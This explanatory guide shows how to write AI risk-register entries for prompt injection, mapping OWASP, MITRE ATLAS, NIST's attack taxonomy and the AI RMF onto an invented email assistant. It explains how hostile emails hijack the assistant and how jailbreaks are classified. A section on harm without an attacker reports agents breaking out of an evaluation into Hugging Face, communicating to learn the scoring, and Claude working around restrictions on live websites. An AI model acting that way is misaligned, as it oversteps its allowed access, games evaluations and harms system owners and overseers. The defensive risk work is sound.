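Linking a risk to an OWASP entry is useful, but a company that copies the ten headings into the register's description column has listed topics, not risk scenarios. CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* keeps OWASP's names as headings so that teams can map its guidance to their controls and risk registers. CyberSaint reports that companies typically use the entries themselves as "the technical risk register" beneath a management system from NIST or the standards body ISO.

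If a row contains only "LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure", nobody can estimate its likelihood without knowing which information could leak, to whom and by what route. The row is also hard to assign to an owner, and it is hard to decide when to close it. CyberSaint recognises part of the problem, noting that a ranked list doesn't show what to fund first. It advises connecting each risk to the systems it affects, the business processes those systems run and the probable financial loss.

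A second problem is that entries overlap. IEEE's *Securing the LLM Stack* (2026), a talk on the previous edition, includes a case in which one poisoned document passes through six risk categories. The hostile email to the invented company also fits at least six: LLM01, LLM02 and LLM03 on one list, and ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03 on the other. As with the steps of the ATLAS chain, giving each entry its own row would count one breach several times. OWASP does try to keep its entries distinct. Respan explains, for instance, that Misinformation concerns output that is wrong, while Improper Output Handling concerns unsafe use of output. These distinctions help in choosing a fix, but one event can still fall under several entries.

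According to Respan, OWASP describes its documents as awareness and guidance, not requirements, so ticking off all ten headings on the list doesn't mean an application has passed an OWASP test. OWASP publishes a separate Application Security Verification Standard, with roughly 350 requirements that a tester can check, and is developing an equivalent for AI. A company also shouldn't copy OWASP's ranking into its priority column, because the ranking combines a community vote with incident data from many kinds of application.

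OWASP has more modest aims for the lists. Infosecurity Magazine describes the LLM Top 10 as a way to help developers, data scientists and security professionals improve and prioritise their security strategies. Sotiropoulos presents the agentic list as a "compass" that focuses attention on the top risks and offers examples and mitigations. A team using the lists this way would treat each heading as a question to ask about a particular system.

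Respan suggests a practical way to ask it, which is to name the feature that makes each entry possible. If there isn't one, either the entry doesn't apply or the team has overlooked part of the system. For the email assistant, this produces several different results:

- **LLM01, LLM02 and LLM03** share the existing scenario, in which an outsider's email causes the assistant to disclose a customer's account details.
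- **LLM02** also produces a second scenario if the assistant's logs keep copies of account records. A contractor who can read the logs could then see customer data without permission.
- **LLM06** applies because every incoming email costs money to process. An outsider could send thousands of long emails overnight, leaving the company with a large bill and customers without answers.
- **LLM07** applies because customers act on the replies. The assistant could give a customer the wrong payment deadline, and the company might have to refund the late fee.
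- **LLM09** produces no row, because the assistant finds records by account number and doesn't search by similarity of meaning.

The result for LLM09 would change if the developers let the assistant search past emails for similar questions, so the company should go through the list again whenever the assistant gains a feature.

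## Fixing the meaning: NIST's definitions of attacks on AI

OWASP's entry on prompt injection covers a customer accidentally confusing the email assistant, but the ATLAS technique does not. A register that uses both therefore has to state which events each row covers. NIST's attack taxonomy is the best source for that statement because its main purpose is to define terms.

### What the taxonomy classifies

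The 2025 edition, AI 100-2e2025, sorts attacks along five dimensions. The table's right-hand column applies them to the hostile email in which an attacker asks the assistant for another customer's record.

| Dimension | Main options | Hostile email |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive or generative AI | Generative |
| Stage of the life cycle | Training or deployment | Deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse | Compromise privacy |
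| Attacker's capability | Control of the training data, the model or the resources it reads, or access to send it queries | Control of a resource (the email) |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full (white-box), partial (gray-box) or little to none (black-box) | Black-box |

Predictive AI sorts things into categories, as a spam filter does, or forecasts values. Generative AI produces text, images and other content. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system, and an attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" where security teams would usually write "confidentiality", and they use it to cover the theft of details about the model itself as well. Misuse, which they list only for generative AI, means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

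Capability is probably the most useful of the five for a register, because it shows who could carry out the attack. Anyone who can email the company controls a resource that the assistant reads. Corrupting the model's training data takes a different kind of access, and the company would deal with that risk by checking its supplier rather than restricting the account lookup.

The attacker's goal helps to separate rows that share a method. An injected instruction could make the assistant disclose a record or delay its other work with a long, pointless task. If a customer forwards a thread containing hostile text, the assistant might reply with a fraudster's bank details. The technique is the same in each case, but the harm is different and the risk owner may be too.

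### The index and its identifiers

In the 2025 edition, NIST added an index that gives each attack an identifier beginning with "NISTAML". The index lists 23 attacks, 13 of them for generative AI, and groups them by the attacker's goal, with a separate heading for supply chain attacks. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) gives two reasons for the index that matter to a risk register: it allows exact references to attacks, and it helps companies build software that checks compliance.

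These identifiers are the most relevant to an assistant that reads email:

| Identifier | Name in the index | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.015 | Indirect Prompt Injection | A third party plants instructions in material the model reads |
| NISTAML.018 | Prompt Injection | The system's main user attacks it through prompts |
| NISTAML.035 | Prompt Extraction | An attacker obtains the developer's hidden instructions |
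| NISTAML.036 | Leaking information from user interactions | The model persuades a user to reveal something and passes it to the attacker |
| NISTAML.039 | Compromising connected resources | The model leaks private information from systems it can reach |

In the invented company's scenario, the attacker's way in fits NISTAML.015 and what follows fits NISTAML.039. Vassilev and colleagues give a very similar example of NISTAML.039, in which a model built into an email program forwards messages to an inbox the attacker controls.

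The company should copy NIST's definition into its register along with the identifier, because the identifier alone doesn't show the harm. NISTAML.015, for example, appears under availability, integrity and privacy. The index also doesn't fully match the chapters. NISTAML.018 is "Prompt Injection" in the index, but the chapter on it is titled "Direct Prompting Attacks", which is a wider category. Two identifiers for attacks on availability, NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, appear in the chapter on indirect prompt injection but not in the index. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the edition by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the index's first page.

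### How NIST defines prompt injection

Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection by how the application handles text, whatever the attacker wants to achieve. An attack is prompt injection if it exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by someone with more authority, such as the application's designer. Three related terms depend on who supplies the text:

- A direct prompting attack comes from the system's primary user, who sends queries to the model.
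- A direct prompt injection is a direct prompting attack in which the user's text joins higher-trust instructions, such as the developer's.
- An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party who controls something the model reads. The primary user is often the victim.

The email assistant is a borderline case under NIST's definitions, as it was in ATLAS, because the outsider could count as a user or a third party. The company has already chosen the indirect sub-technique in ATLAS, so using NISTAML.015 keeps the entry consistent. The attack is prompt injection either way, because the outsider's text is combined with the developer's instructions.

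### Three test cases

The table shows whether each framework counts an event as prompt injection.

| Case | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026) | NIST taxonomy (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user triggers odd behaviour by accident | No | Yes | No |
| A user talks the model out of its safety rules (a jailbreak) | Yes, with its own identifier | Yes | Only if the user's text joins a higher-trust prompt |
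| An outsider puts a hostile instruction in an email | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a customer, meaning no harm, pastes in an old message to a colleague that includes the line "send me the full account history", and the assistant obeys it. OWASP's definition in LLM01 includes this event because it covers legitimate users. ATLAS's definition excludes it because it requires an adversary, and NIST's does because it requires an attack. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude flaws that cause failures without an attack. Vassilev's slides class errors and hallucinations separately, as "inherent" risk, which other standards address.

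US agencies have named one kind of event that has no attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) as significant action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's policies or controls, when neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The accident might qualify if the assistant opened an account that was off limits, but not if it only gave an odd reply. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

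Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* reports that ATLAS and the 2025 edition of the OWASP list both treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. ATLAS gives jailbreaking its own identifier, AML.T0054, so searching the register only for AML.T0051, the identifier for prompt injection, would miss it. OWASP's 2026 wording covers input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend, which includes jailbreaks.

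Under NIST's definitions, whether a direct prompting attack is also a prompt injection depends on the application. If someone persuades a model to write malware and the model has no developer instructions, that is a direct prompting attack but not a prompt injection. The same request to the company's assistant could be both, because the assistant always adds the customer's text to the developer's instructions.

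All three frameworks' definitions cover the hostile email, the company's main scenario, so it belongs in the register under any of them. The choice of definition affects which other events belong in the same row.

### The dispute over jailbreaks

Simon Willison, whose "lethal trifecta" OWASP cites, also coined the term "prompt injection". He explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection and used it to describe mixing trusted and untrusted content in the same context. A maxime.sh blog post, *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, reproduces the test that follows from this definition: if an application doesn't join trusted and untrusted text, the attack isn't prompt injection. Willison defines jailbreaking as an attempt to get past the safety filters built into the model.

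NIST's previous edition didn't use this test. NIST (2024) defined a direct prompt injection as a user injecting text "intended to alter the behavior of the LLM", and called it a jailbreak if the purpose was abuse. Taken literally, that definition would include a user who asks for shorter answers. In a note on that edition, Willison objected that it misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The confusion was common at the time. Willison (2024) complained that March that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

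Sander Schulhoff was one of them. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, he describes changing his mind after a discussion on X. Riley Goodside had shown an attack that used invisible text, another user questioned whether it was prompt injection, and Willison explained the distinction.

The two attacks can need different defences, because a company can restrict what its own application does with untrusted text but has little control over the safety training of a model it buys. Grouping them still has some merit, as Pillar Security concedes, because both manipulate a model with crafted input and a single heading keeps a taxonomy simple.

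The 2025 edition mostly follows Willison. Its glossary defines prompt injection as an attack that relies on joining texts together, and a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, which need not be an injection. But the only attack listed under misuse in the index, NISTAML.018, is still named "Prompt Injection", so anyone who works from the index alone will file jailbreaks as prompt injection. The chapter on indirect prompt injection also lists jailbreaking as a technique, although by the glossary's definition only the primary user can jailbreak a model.

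### The November 2026 draft

On 9 November 2026 Vassilev and colleagues released a draft successor, SP 2400-102e2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents and includes a second index for attacks on them. That could help the invented company, since the 2025 edition has one short section on agents and describes security research on them as early-stage.

The draft's "SI" wording seems to cover an email assistant as well as far more capable systems. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act autonomously towards a specified goal. Apart from the label, this is almost the same as the definition of an agent in the 2025 taxonomy, and the email assistant fits both. NIST has also changed its general web pages, but the description of the main image on its topic page, *Super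 intelligence* (2017), still refers to "different areas of AI". Searches for guidance on NIST's site may therefore need both terms.

Until NIST finalizes the draft, the company should cite the 2025 edition. Comments could still change the draft's wording and numbering, so a register that cites it may later point to a definition that no longer exists.

### Why a register needs a definition field

Suppose that in one month the company logs 25 customers who confused the assistant by accident, 10 who tried to make it break its rules, and five emails from outsiders that contained hidden instructions. A team using OWASP's definition would report 40 prompt injections. A team using NIST's would report 15, as would a team using ATLAS if it also counted AML.T0054.

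Some people use the term more narrowly still. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, describing prompt injections as malicious instructions that attackers hide in websites, emails or other sources. Under that definition, the total is five. If a company switched from the widest definition to the narrowest, its count would fall by almost 90%, but it would be no safer.

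The definition also affects the response. Against direct attacks, Vassilev and colleagues suggest monitoring users and possibly banning those who appear malicious. That could be the wrong response to an indirect attack. If a customer forwards a supplier's email without noticing the instruction hidden in it, a ban would punish the victim and do nothing to stop more such emails from the supplier's account. For indirect attacks, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that an injection will succeed, for example by using several models with different permissions or by letting a model reach untrusted data only through a well-defined interface.

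A written definition also helps when buying software. Pillar Security notes that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying whether they mean jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect injection or some combination. A buyer with a definition can ask for test results on the attacks in the register. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* blames several breaches in 2025 on companies defending against both attacks in the same way. Correct terminology alone wouldn't have prevented them, since a team can classify an attack correctly and still give its agent too much access.

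For the invented company, the field could read:

> Prompt injection (NIST AI 100-2e2025, NISTAML.015) is an attack in which a third party places text in material the assistant reads and exploits the fact that this text is joined to the developer's instructions. The definition includes hostile emails and attachments, but excludes accidents and customers' jailbreaks.

The register should still cover the excluded events. An accidental disclosure harms the customer as much as a deliberate one, so the company should either give it a separate row or explicitly widen this one. Either option works if every team chooses the same one.

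### Whether a research taxonomy belongs in a register

One objection is that the taxonomy is too detailed for a risk register. Many of its 23 attacks concern model training, which a company that buys its model doesn't do, and a customer service manager doesn't need to distinguish gray-box from black-box attacks. The taxonomy is also based on a review of research literature. In the chapter on indirect prompt injection, for example, all the techniques for disrupting availability come from a single research paper. Vassilev and colleagues call their definitions a starting point and not an exhaustive list.

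This is a good reason not to use the index as a checklist or as evidence of likelihood. It matters less when the company takes a definition from the index, because the company needs only one or two of the identifiers. A company that trains its own models would need more.

The more serious complaint is that the definitions are unstable. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was a forerunner, issued as draft IR 8269, and four of its five authors were from MITRE. The AI 100-2 series replaced that draft, and the new draft belongs to a third series. NIST changed its definition of a jailbreak in the 14 months between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Vassilev's slides describe the taxonomy as "maintained annually", so more changes are likely.

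But each edition is a separate, dated document, and a new one doesn't change the text of earlier ones. A row that quotes the 2025 definition will mean the same thing in 2028, even if NIST has renamed the attack by then. To adopt a newer definition, the company would have to choose a date for the change and recount some earlier incidents under the new wording. Otherwise, a jump in the figures could reflect only the change in definition.

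## Starting from the system's context: the MAP function of the NIST AI RMF

NIST's definition determines which events count as prompt injection, but the entry also has to describe the consequences for a particular system. These depend on what the company uses the system for, what the system relies on and who would be harmed if it went wrong. Map, one of the four functions of the AI RMF, covers these subjects. A team that starts with Map can fill in much of an entry before anyone has named an attack, which is useful but also risky.

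### Map among the four functions

The AI RMF has 72 subcategories, 18 of them in Map, each describing an outcome an organisation should reach. Govern applies across the other three functions, and NIST treats the results of Map as the basis for Measure and Manage. A team can't sensibly choose what to test, or where to spend money, until it knows what the system does and whom it affects.

NIST says that an organisation should know enough by the end of Map to make a first decision on whether to build or deploy the system. The invented company would consider whether it needs an email assistant as part of Map, and could use ATLAS and the OWASP lists to help secure it.

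The subcategories do not prescribe methods. NIST suggests some in a companion guide, the AI RMF Playbook, which has a chapter for each function. This section uses the *Map* chapter.

### The subcategories that feed a register

Eight of Map's subcategories supply something that a register needs. NIST doesn't match them to register columns, so the right-hand column below shows one reasonable way to match them, based on the template from Quinn and colleagues.

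| Subcategory | What the organisation documents | Register field |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1 | The system's purpose, users, setting and possible effects | Risk description: what is at stake and for whom |
| Map 1.5 | How much risk the organisation will accept | Response type: when "accept" is allowed |
| Map 2.1 | The task, and the kind of AI that performs it | Risk description: the system |
| Map 2.2 | The limits of what the system knows, and how people use and check its output | Risk description: the cause. Assumptions go in the risk detail record |
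| Map 3.5 | How people oversee the system | Response description: human checks |
| Map 4.1 | Technical and legal risks from components, including other companies' software and data | Risk description and category: supplier risks |
| Map 4.2 | Controls on those components | Response description: supplier controls |
| Map 5.1 | The likelihood and magnitude of each impact | Likelihood and impact |

**Purpose and context (Map 1.1).** NIST suggests writing down the task, the minimum functionality and whether the system will support or replace human decisions. It also suggests looking for an alternative without AI. If most customers only want to know what they owe, a web page that shows each customer's invoices after login would be enough, and it would have no language model for an outsider to manipulate.

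**Risk tolerance (Map 1.5).** NIST suggests setting a maximum level of risk above which the organisation won't deploy a system, or will retire it early. The decision should be independent of anyone's financial or reputational stake in the project. A risk that is too difficult to map can itself be a reason not to deploy.

The template has no column for risk tolerance, and the company shouldn't add one, because a risk owner could then adjust the limit in each row to fit the risk. Instead, the company should set one limit for each kind of harm and apply it to every row that involves that harm. Each limit has to be specific enough to rule something out. "Low tolerance for privacy risk" is too vague to do that, so a better limit would be "no single email may expose another customer's record".

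**Task and limits (Map 2.1 and 2.2).** The narrower the task, the easier it is to identify what could go wrong. NIST's suggestions include documenting uses outside the system's intended purpose, the data and other AI systems it depends on, and its connections to outside networks. The connections matter most for prompt injection because hostile text has to arrive through one of them. A limit can also be the cause in a risk scenario. For example, an assistant that can't verify who wrote an email may accept a stranger's claim to be a customer.

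**Human oversight (Map 3.5).** This field is the easiest to fill in badly. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for language model applications and finds that the literature often invokes human oversight without stating which person reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. "Staff oversee the assistant" omits all three details. An entry that includes them would be "A customer service employee compares each reply with the sender's account number and can refuse to send it."

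NIST also suggests evaluating whether oversight works, and repeating the evaluation after major changes. The company could put test replies containing a fictional customer's details into the approval queue and count how many the employees catch. That count would be much better evidence of working oversight than a policy requiring employees to check replies.

Map 4.1 and 4.2 cover third-party components. The company may be using a language model that a supplier trained, and may know little about how it was trained. NIST suggests keeping an inventory of outside components and reviewing suppliers' contracts, test results and release schedules. If a supplier obstructs this work, NIST suggests treating that as a sign of increased risk.

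**Likelihood and magnitude (Map 5.1).** NIST lists several kinds of evidence for these estimates: expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, and feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system. The company still has to turn this evidence into a figure. The scale can be as simple as red, amber and green or as elaborate as a simulation, but the organisation should use the same one for all its AI systems.

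Map 5.1 also covers beneficial impacts. They don't need a row in the register, but the people deciding whether to deploy the system need to see them next to the risks.

### Whether the Playbook asks for a register

The Playbook's Map chapter recommends documentation but doesn't mention a risk register. Other chapters suggest records that resemble one. *Govern* recommends an inventory of AI systems, a uniform risk scale and a score that combines impact with likelihood. *Manage* recommends keeping risk documentation in an organised, secure repository and recording residual risks in response plans.

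A company could do all of this and still have no risk register. It might have an excellent impact assessment for every system but no single list showing which risk to deal with first. It could also ignore most of the suggestions, since NIST describes the Playbook as voluntary and "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety".

NIST makes its case for registers in its guidance on cybersecurity and enterprise risk, including the reports by Quinn and colleagues and by Witte. *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026), which announces Witte's draft, includes "super intelligence", NIST's new term for AI, among the technology risks that an organisation should bring together. Describing these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms is meant to let executives compare them with other risks. Comments on the draft close on 7 December.

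The two sets of guidance fit together well enough. The company can use the AI RMF to work out what it needs to find out about the assistant, then record the findings in the register in a form that executives can rank.

The company needs the register as well as the inventory because the inventory lists systems rather than risks. The email assistant would appear once in the inventory but several times in the register, once for each risk. Each register entry should include the system's inventory number so that the company can find every related row when it retires the assistant.

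### Where Govern, Measure and Manage take over

Several fields in the entry come from functions other than Map, but Map supplies so much of the description that a team may be tempted to label the whole entry "Map".

| Subcategory | What it covers | Register field |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6 | An inventory of AI systems | Link to the system |
| Govern 2.1 | Clear roles and responsibilities | Risk owner |
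| Measure 2.7 | Evaluation of security and resilience | Test results behind the likelihood |
| Measure 3.1 | Tracking of risks over time | Status |
| Manage 1.2 | Priorities for treatment | Priority |
| Manage 1.3 | Responses to high-priority risks | Response type and description |
| Manage 1.4 | Documentation of residual risks | Residual risk |
| Manage 2.1 | Resources for managing the risk | Response cost |

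These labels help the company see which work it hasn't done. An entry that cites only Map subcategories may have a carefully written scenario, but it has no test results, no decision about how to treat the risk and perhaps no owner. Once the red team has sent its hostile emails under Measure 2.7, the company should revise the likelihood it recorded under Map 5.1. NIST expects companies to move back and forth between functions in this way.

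Under Measure 2.6, on safety, the organisation should demonstrate before deployment that the residual risk doesn't exceed its risk tolerance. A vague tolerance under Map 1.5 would make that demonstration meaningless, since almost any test result could pass.

In a risk register, "residual risk" means the risk that remains once the controls are in place. But NIST defines negative residual risk in Manage 1.4 as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", and includes risks that an organisation has accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated. If the company limits the assistant to the sender's own account, the remaining danger from a hijacked customer mailbox is residual risk in the register's sense. A reader of Manage 1.4 might leave it out because the company has substantially mitigated the original risk. The register should use its own definition throughout.

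Manage 1.4 adds a duty to other people that the register template lacks. It covers residual risks to end users and to organisations that acquire the system, and NIST suggests procedures for disclosing those risks to them. A company that sells its email assistant to other businesses would need to tell them that an injection could still succeed and what conditions they must meet to use the product safely.

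### Prompt injection in the Generative AI Profile

NIST covers prompt injection in a companion document, the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1). The AI RMF Core doesn't mention it. A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or sector. NIST released this one on 26 July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*.

The profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. It lists prompt injection under information security, as one way attackers can exploit a generative system. It separates direct from indirect injection, and the hostile email counts as indirect.

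The 12 headings could be the values in the register's risk category column. The hostile email would go under information security. A reply that confidently gives the wrong payment deadline would go under confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination. Executives could then quickly see whether the company's AI risks are mainly attacks or errors.

The second half of the profile consists of suggested actions. NIST groups them by AI RMF subcategory, labels each with the risks it addresses, and gives each an identifier that begins with an abbreviation of the subcategory, such as "MS-2.7" for Measure 2.7. One action under Measure 2.7 is to have a red team test the system's resistance to attacks such as prompt injection. The test falls under Measure, but the context that makes its result important comes from Map.

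The company should take action identifiers from the final edition, because the April 2024 draft, which is also on NIST's website, may number them differently. The 2025 attack taxonomy is a better source than the profile for the definition of prompt injection, because it is newer and more exact about who supplies the hostile text. Adding the profile's definition as well would give the register two meanings for one term.

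### The same attack in two organisations

Identical AI systems can carry different risks in different contexts. Suppose a florist and a women's refuge use the same email assistant, with the same model, tools and permissions. An outsider sends each the same hostile email, and both assistants reply with another person's address. The ATLAS techniques, OWASP entries and NIST definition are the same in both cases, but at the florist a stranger learns where somebody had flowers delivered, while at the refuge a violent former partner may learn where a resident is living.

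If both organisations started from the weakness, they would see that the assistant can open too many records, but the refuge wouldn't see that a single disclosure could lead to someone's death. Context also affects likelihood, because the refuge can expect some outsiders to have a strong motive to look for its residents. The florist might reasonably limit the assistant's permissions and accept the remaining risk, while the refuge should probably keep residents' addresses where the assistant can't access them, or not use an assistant.

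Context can also suggest a control that doesn't involve security technology, such as limiting what the system can say. NIST contrasts open-ended public chatbots, whose risks are numerous and hard to map, with a chatbot that does one task by sending template replies along a fixed path. The refuge could let software choose among ten approved replies, none of which contains personal details. An injected instruction might then make the software choose the wrong reply, but couldn't make it disclose an address.

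Some harms would be hard to find by starting from either an attack or a weakness. The email assistant might misunderstand customers who write in their second language more often than it misunderstands other customers, causing them to pay more late fees. Nobody has attacked the system, and its permissions may be correct. A developer could file each wrong answer under OWASP's Misinformation entry without noticing that the errors fall mainly on one group. Asking who or what could be harmed, when and how, as NIST suggests, is more likely to reveal the pattern. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, covers testing for it.

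### Harm without an attacker

Two cases from 2026 show that serious incidents can also begin with the AI system. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring worked.

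In October, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Hugging Face could record the July incident as an attack, since someone else's agents broke into its systems. But if OpenAI's register had listed only threats from outsiders, it would have had no row for harm its own agents might cause to others. The same difference applies between Anthropic and the website owners.

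US agencies now plan for both kinds of event. NIST, NSA and CISA have issued guidance on control incidents, in which neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent's actions. It includes a step for checking and strengthening containment before the agents resume work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report examines attacks on AI systems together with harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

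A team can identify such a risk in advance at several points in Map. Under Map 2.2, NIST suggests documenting a system's connections to the internet and any harm they could cause. Under Map 2.3, it suggests checking for capabilities the developers did not plan, and revisiting earlier risk decisions if the team finds such capabilities. A scenario based on those suggestions might read: "While pursuing its task, the agent reaches a system outside the test and changes something there, harming the system's owner."

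However, Map wouldn't necessarily have prevented either incident. A team could have written "the agents are isolated" under Map 2.2 in good faith and been wrong. The team also needed to test that statement, which belongs to Measure, and to have a way to shut the agents down, which comes under Manage 2.4.

OWASP's lists could also have turned up these risks. Its agentic list includes Rogue Agents, and the Excessive Agency entry in its LLM Top 10 would have prompted questions about what the agents could reach. The case for starting from context is stronger when the alternative is ATLAS or the NIST taxonomy, since both exclude events that have no adversary.

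The cases are also a poor guide to likelihood for most companies, because they involved some of the world's most capable agents and many of the actions took place during tests. An assistant that can only look up accounts and send replies can do far fewer unexpected things. The company should still consider what the assistant might do without an attacker, and reconsider this whenever the developers add a tool.

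### How an entry can be complete and still miss the attack

The main objection to starting with Map is that its outcomes are broad enough for a team to satisfy on paper. Consider this entry for the email assistant:

> **Purpose:** answer customers' questions about invoices. **Tolerance:** low. **Task:** generate replies with a language model. **Limits:** may make mistakes. **Oversight:** staff monitor the system. **Supplier:** established company, contract reviewed. **Likelihood of a data breach:** low. **Impact:** medium.

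The entry has something for all eight subcategories, but the team could have written it without considering that a stranger could send the assistant an instruction. The team rated the likelihood as low only because they couldn't think of how a breach would happen.

An anonymous online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, similarly argues that the framework describes what to achieve but not how, and that it has no testable control requirements. The guide also rates the framework as partly covering three of OWASP's ten agentic risks and not covering the other seven. That count is only a rough indication, because the guide's names for two of the risks differ from OWASP's. The general point is still correct, since none of the eight subcategories names an attack.

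Airia's *Working Checklists for the NIST AI RMF* focuses more on how teams work. Airia, a software vendor, believes that almost everyone does some risk assessment before launch, but that many do it badly. The team that built the system fills in a form, nobody with a different perspective reviews it, and nobody looks at it again once the system is in use. This is a vendor's opinion, not a measurement of how often this happens, but the invented entry above shows how easily it could happen.

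NIST made the framework broad deliberately. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as independent of any sector or use case, so the same wording has to work for a hospital's diagnostic tool and a bank's fraud detector. A list of attacks from January 2023 would also be out of date by now. A team that follows the rest of the framework has more protection than the form suggests, because Measure 1.3 involves experts who weren't the system's front-line developers and Measure 2.7 covers security evaluation.

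These protections apply only if the company chooses to use them, since the framework is voluntary and organisations may select only some subcategories. A company that selects only Map could produce the entry above and report that it follows the AI RMF.

NIST asks who or what could be harmed, when and how, but not who or what would cause the harm. To correct much of the problem, the company should add that question and refuse to accept a likelihood until the entry includes an answer. The answer should cite an ATLAS technique for an attack, or name the weakness or limit that allows an accident. A likelihood of "low" would then refer to a specific attack or accident, so a reviewer could dispute it.

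### The revision of the AI RMF

As of early December 2026, the current AI RMF is still version 1.0, from January 2023. NIST says it is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards. No draft of the revision appears to have come out yet. NIST's AI topic page, last changed on 30 September, still listed the framework under its old name.

Some of the changes are predictable because, according to NIST, the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Govern 3 and Map 1.2 are the parts of the Core most likely to change, since both refer to diversity. The eight subcategories that feed the register are less likely to change. Of these, Map 1.1 is the most likely, because it includes "the planet" among those that a system might affect.

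The numbering could still change. If NIST deleted Map 1.2 and renumbered the rest, risk tolerance would move from Map 1.5 to Map 1.4, and a register that cited only "Map 1.5" would point to the wrong outcome. Entries should therefore include the version, as in "AI RMF 1.0, Map 1.5". The company should also keep its row on wrong payment deadlines even if NIST removes the word "misinformation", because a customer who pays late on the assistant's advice will still want the late fee refunded.

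NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure and released a concept note for it in April 2026. Operators of water or power networks should watch for that profile, which may contain more specific practices than Map does. A company whose assistant answers questions about invoices does not need to wait for either document, because it will need the same facts about the assistant under any edition.

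## One risk entry written from start to finish

Suppose a developer at the invented company reads about prompt injection and adds a row to the register:

> Prompt injection: high. Owner: security team.

The row is true, but nobody can act on it. A tester wouldn't know what to send, and a developer wouldn't know which permission to remove. "High" could describe how often hostile emails arrive, how often they work or how much harm a leak would do. Six steps turn the row into a usable entry.

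### Step 1: Describe the system and what it can reach

The first draft doesn't name a system, so the team begins with one:

> The email assistant (inventory number AI-03) answers customers' questions about invoices, using a language model from an outside supplier. It reads the text of every email sent to the customer service address. It can open any customer's account record and send a reply to any address, and no employee checks the replies. It doesn't open attachments or keep notes between emails.

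The entry will need another review if a new feature makes the last sentence of the description untrue. The developers should check the whole description against the assistant's actual login and settings, because a design document may list only the permissions the assistant was meant to have.

A checklist can help the team find what it has left out. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE framework for securing systems that contain AI, divides such a system into four elements: its environment (the network, computing and storage), the AI platform (the software), the model, and the data that trains or tunes the model. This list would remind the team to include the supplier's model and the mail server. Incoming emails don't clearly fit any of the four, since they don't train or tune the model. The team needs a separate line for what the assistant reads, because the attack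 arrives through those emails.

### Step 2: Write the risk scenario

The description covers what the assistant can do, but not what could go wrong. A scenario adds that, and a fixed sentence pattern makes it harder to leave out a part:

> Because [someone does something] and [the system allows it], [an event happens], which [harms someone in a particular way].

The cause has two halves, the threat and the weakness. For the assistant, the team writes:

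> An outsider hides an instruction in an email. The assistant can open any account and reply without anyone checking, so it sends the outsider another customer's record. This puts that customer at risk of fraud and causes a data breach for the company.

The event should be something that people could later agree did or didn't happen, such as "the assistant sends one customer's record to somebody else" rather than "the assistant is insecure". The harm should have a victim, so "reputational damage" is enough only if the writer adds whose opinion changes and what they would do about it.

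Ratings, identifiers and controls don't belong in the sentence because they change more often than the scenario does. A missing control is also a poor choice of cause. If the team wrote "because the assistant has no input filter", adding a filter would look like the answer before anyone had considered the permissions.

The team also has to decide when to start another row. Rewording the hostile email doesn't require one, because the event and the harm stay the same. A hostile instruction that makes the assistant send a customer a fraudster's bank details needs a new row, because the customer loses money and no record leaks. The mix-up between two customers with the same name is harder to decide, because it produces the same event with no attacker. The company should give the mix-up its own row, because the evidence for its likelihood comes from ordinary errors rather than attacks.

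### Step 3: Attach the frameworks

People inside the company can understand the scenario, but it uses only the company's own words. Identifiers connect it to test methods, advice and other departments' registers. The team attaches these:

- **MITRE ATLAS:** AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection, and the four other techniques in the attack chain. The red team uses them to plan its test emails.
- **OWASP LLM Top 10:** LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection, for the way in, and LLM03:2026, Excessive Agency, for the permissions. Developers use them to look up mitigations.
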